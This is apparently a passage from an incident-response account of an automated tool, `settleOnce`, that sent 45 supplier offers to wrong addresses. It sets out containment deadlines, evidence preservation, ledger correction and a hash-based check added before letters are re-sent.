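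At 9:20, a supplier calls to say it has received an offer meant for another company. Lopez stops the letters at 9:25, after 70 have gone out.

| Deadline | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 9:25 | Lopez | Block all letters and ledger entries, then pause the run |
| 9:35 | Lead engineer | Revoke `settleOnce`'s credentials; confirm that no process is running and no letter is waiting to go out |
| 10:00 | Lead engineer | Copy the logs, the saved offers and every version of the supplier list |
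| 10:30 | Lead engineer and Tom Reed | Compare each address used with the list from 7 December |
| 11:00 | Lopez | Call the suppliers affected; ask the company's lawyer about duties to report |
| End of the day | Accounts staff | Correct the list and the ledger |
| Next day | Head of accounts and lead engineer | Decide whether to approve a new version |

Nobody should correct the supplier list before 10:00, because the faulty version is the best evidence of which letters went wrong.

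The comparison finds 45 letters with a wrong address and 25 with the right one. Just before Lopez blocked `settleOnce`, it also recorded a 71st offer in the ledger, but there is no confirmation from the email service for that one. Reed asks the email provider whether the letter went out and treats it as unsent only if the provider confirms that it wasn't sent.

Lopez asks each company that received someone else's offer to delete the letter. She also tells each supplier whose offer went to the wrong company what information that company has seen. Staff should take the phone numbers from the list of 7 December. They shouldn't send the apology through `settleOnce`, because an automatic apology to the same wrong addresses would make things worse.

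Staff should also sort the replies to the 45 letters before any reach an agent. A company that received the wrong letter might answer "we accept", and an agent reading this in the next round could take it as the real supplier's agreement.

To correct the ledger, staff mark the 45 offers as withdrawn and leave the 25 good ones alone. Each of the 45 then needs a new offer number. If staff ran `settleOnce` again with the old numbers, its duplicate check would match the existing keys, treat the letters as already sent, and send nothing to the 45 suppliers.

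The new version adds a hash of the supplier list to the approval record, and `settleOnce` checks the current list against it before sending each letter. The engineer tests this by changing one address in a copy of the list and checking that the letter isn't sent. After the new approval, the system sends ten letters that a member of staff has compared with the suppliers' files. The comparison takes half an hour, at three minutes a letter. If all ten reach the right suppliers, the system sends the rest of the 45, and then the letters that were still waiting when Lopez stopped the run.
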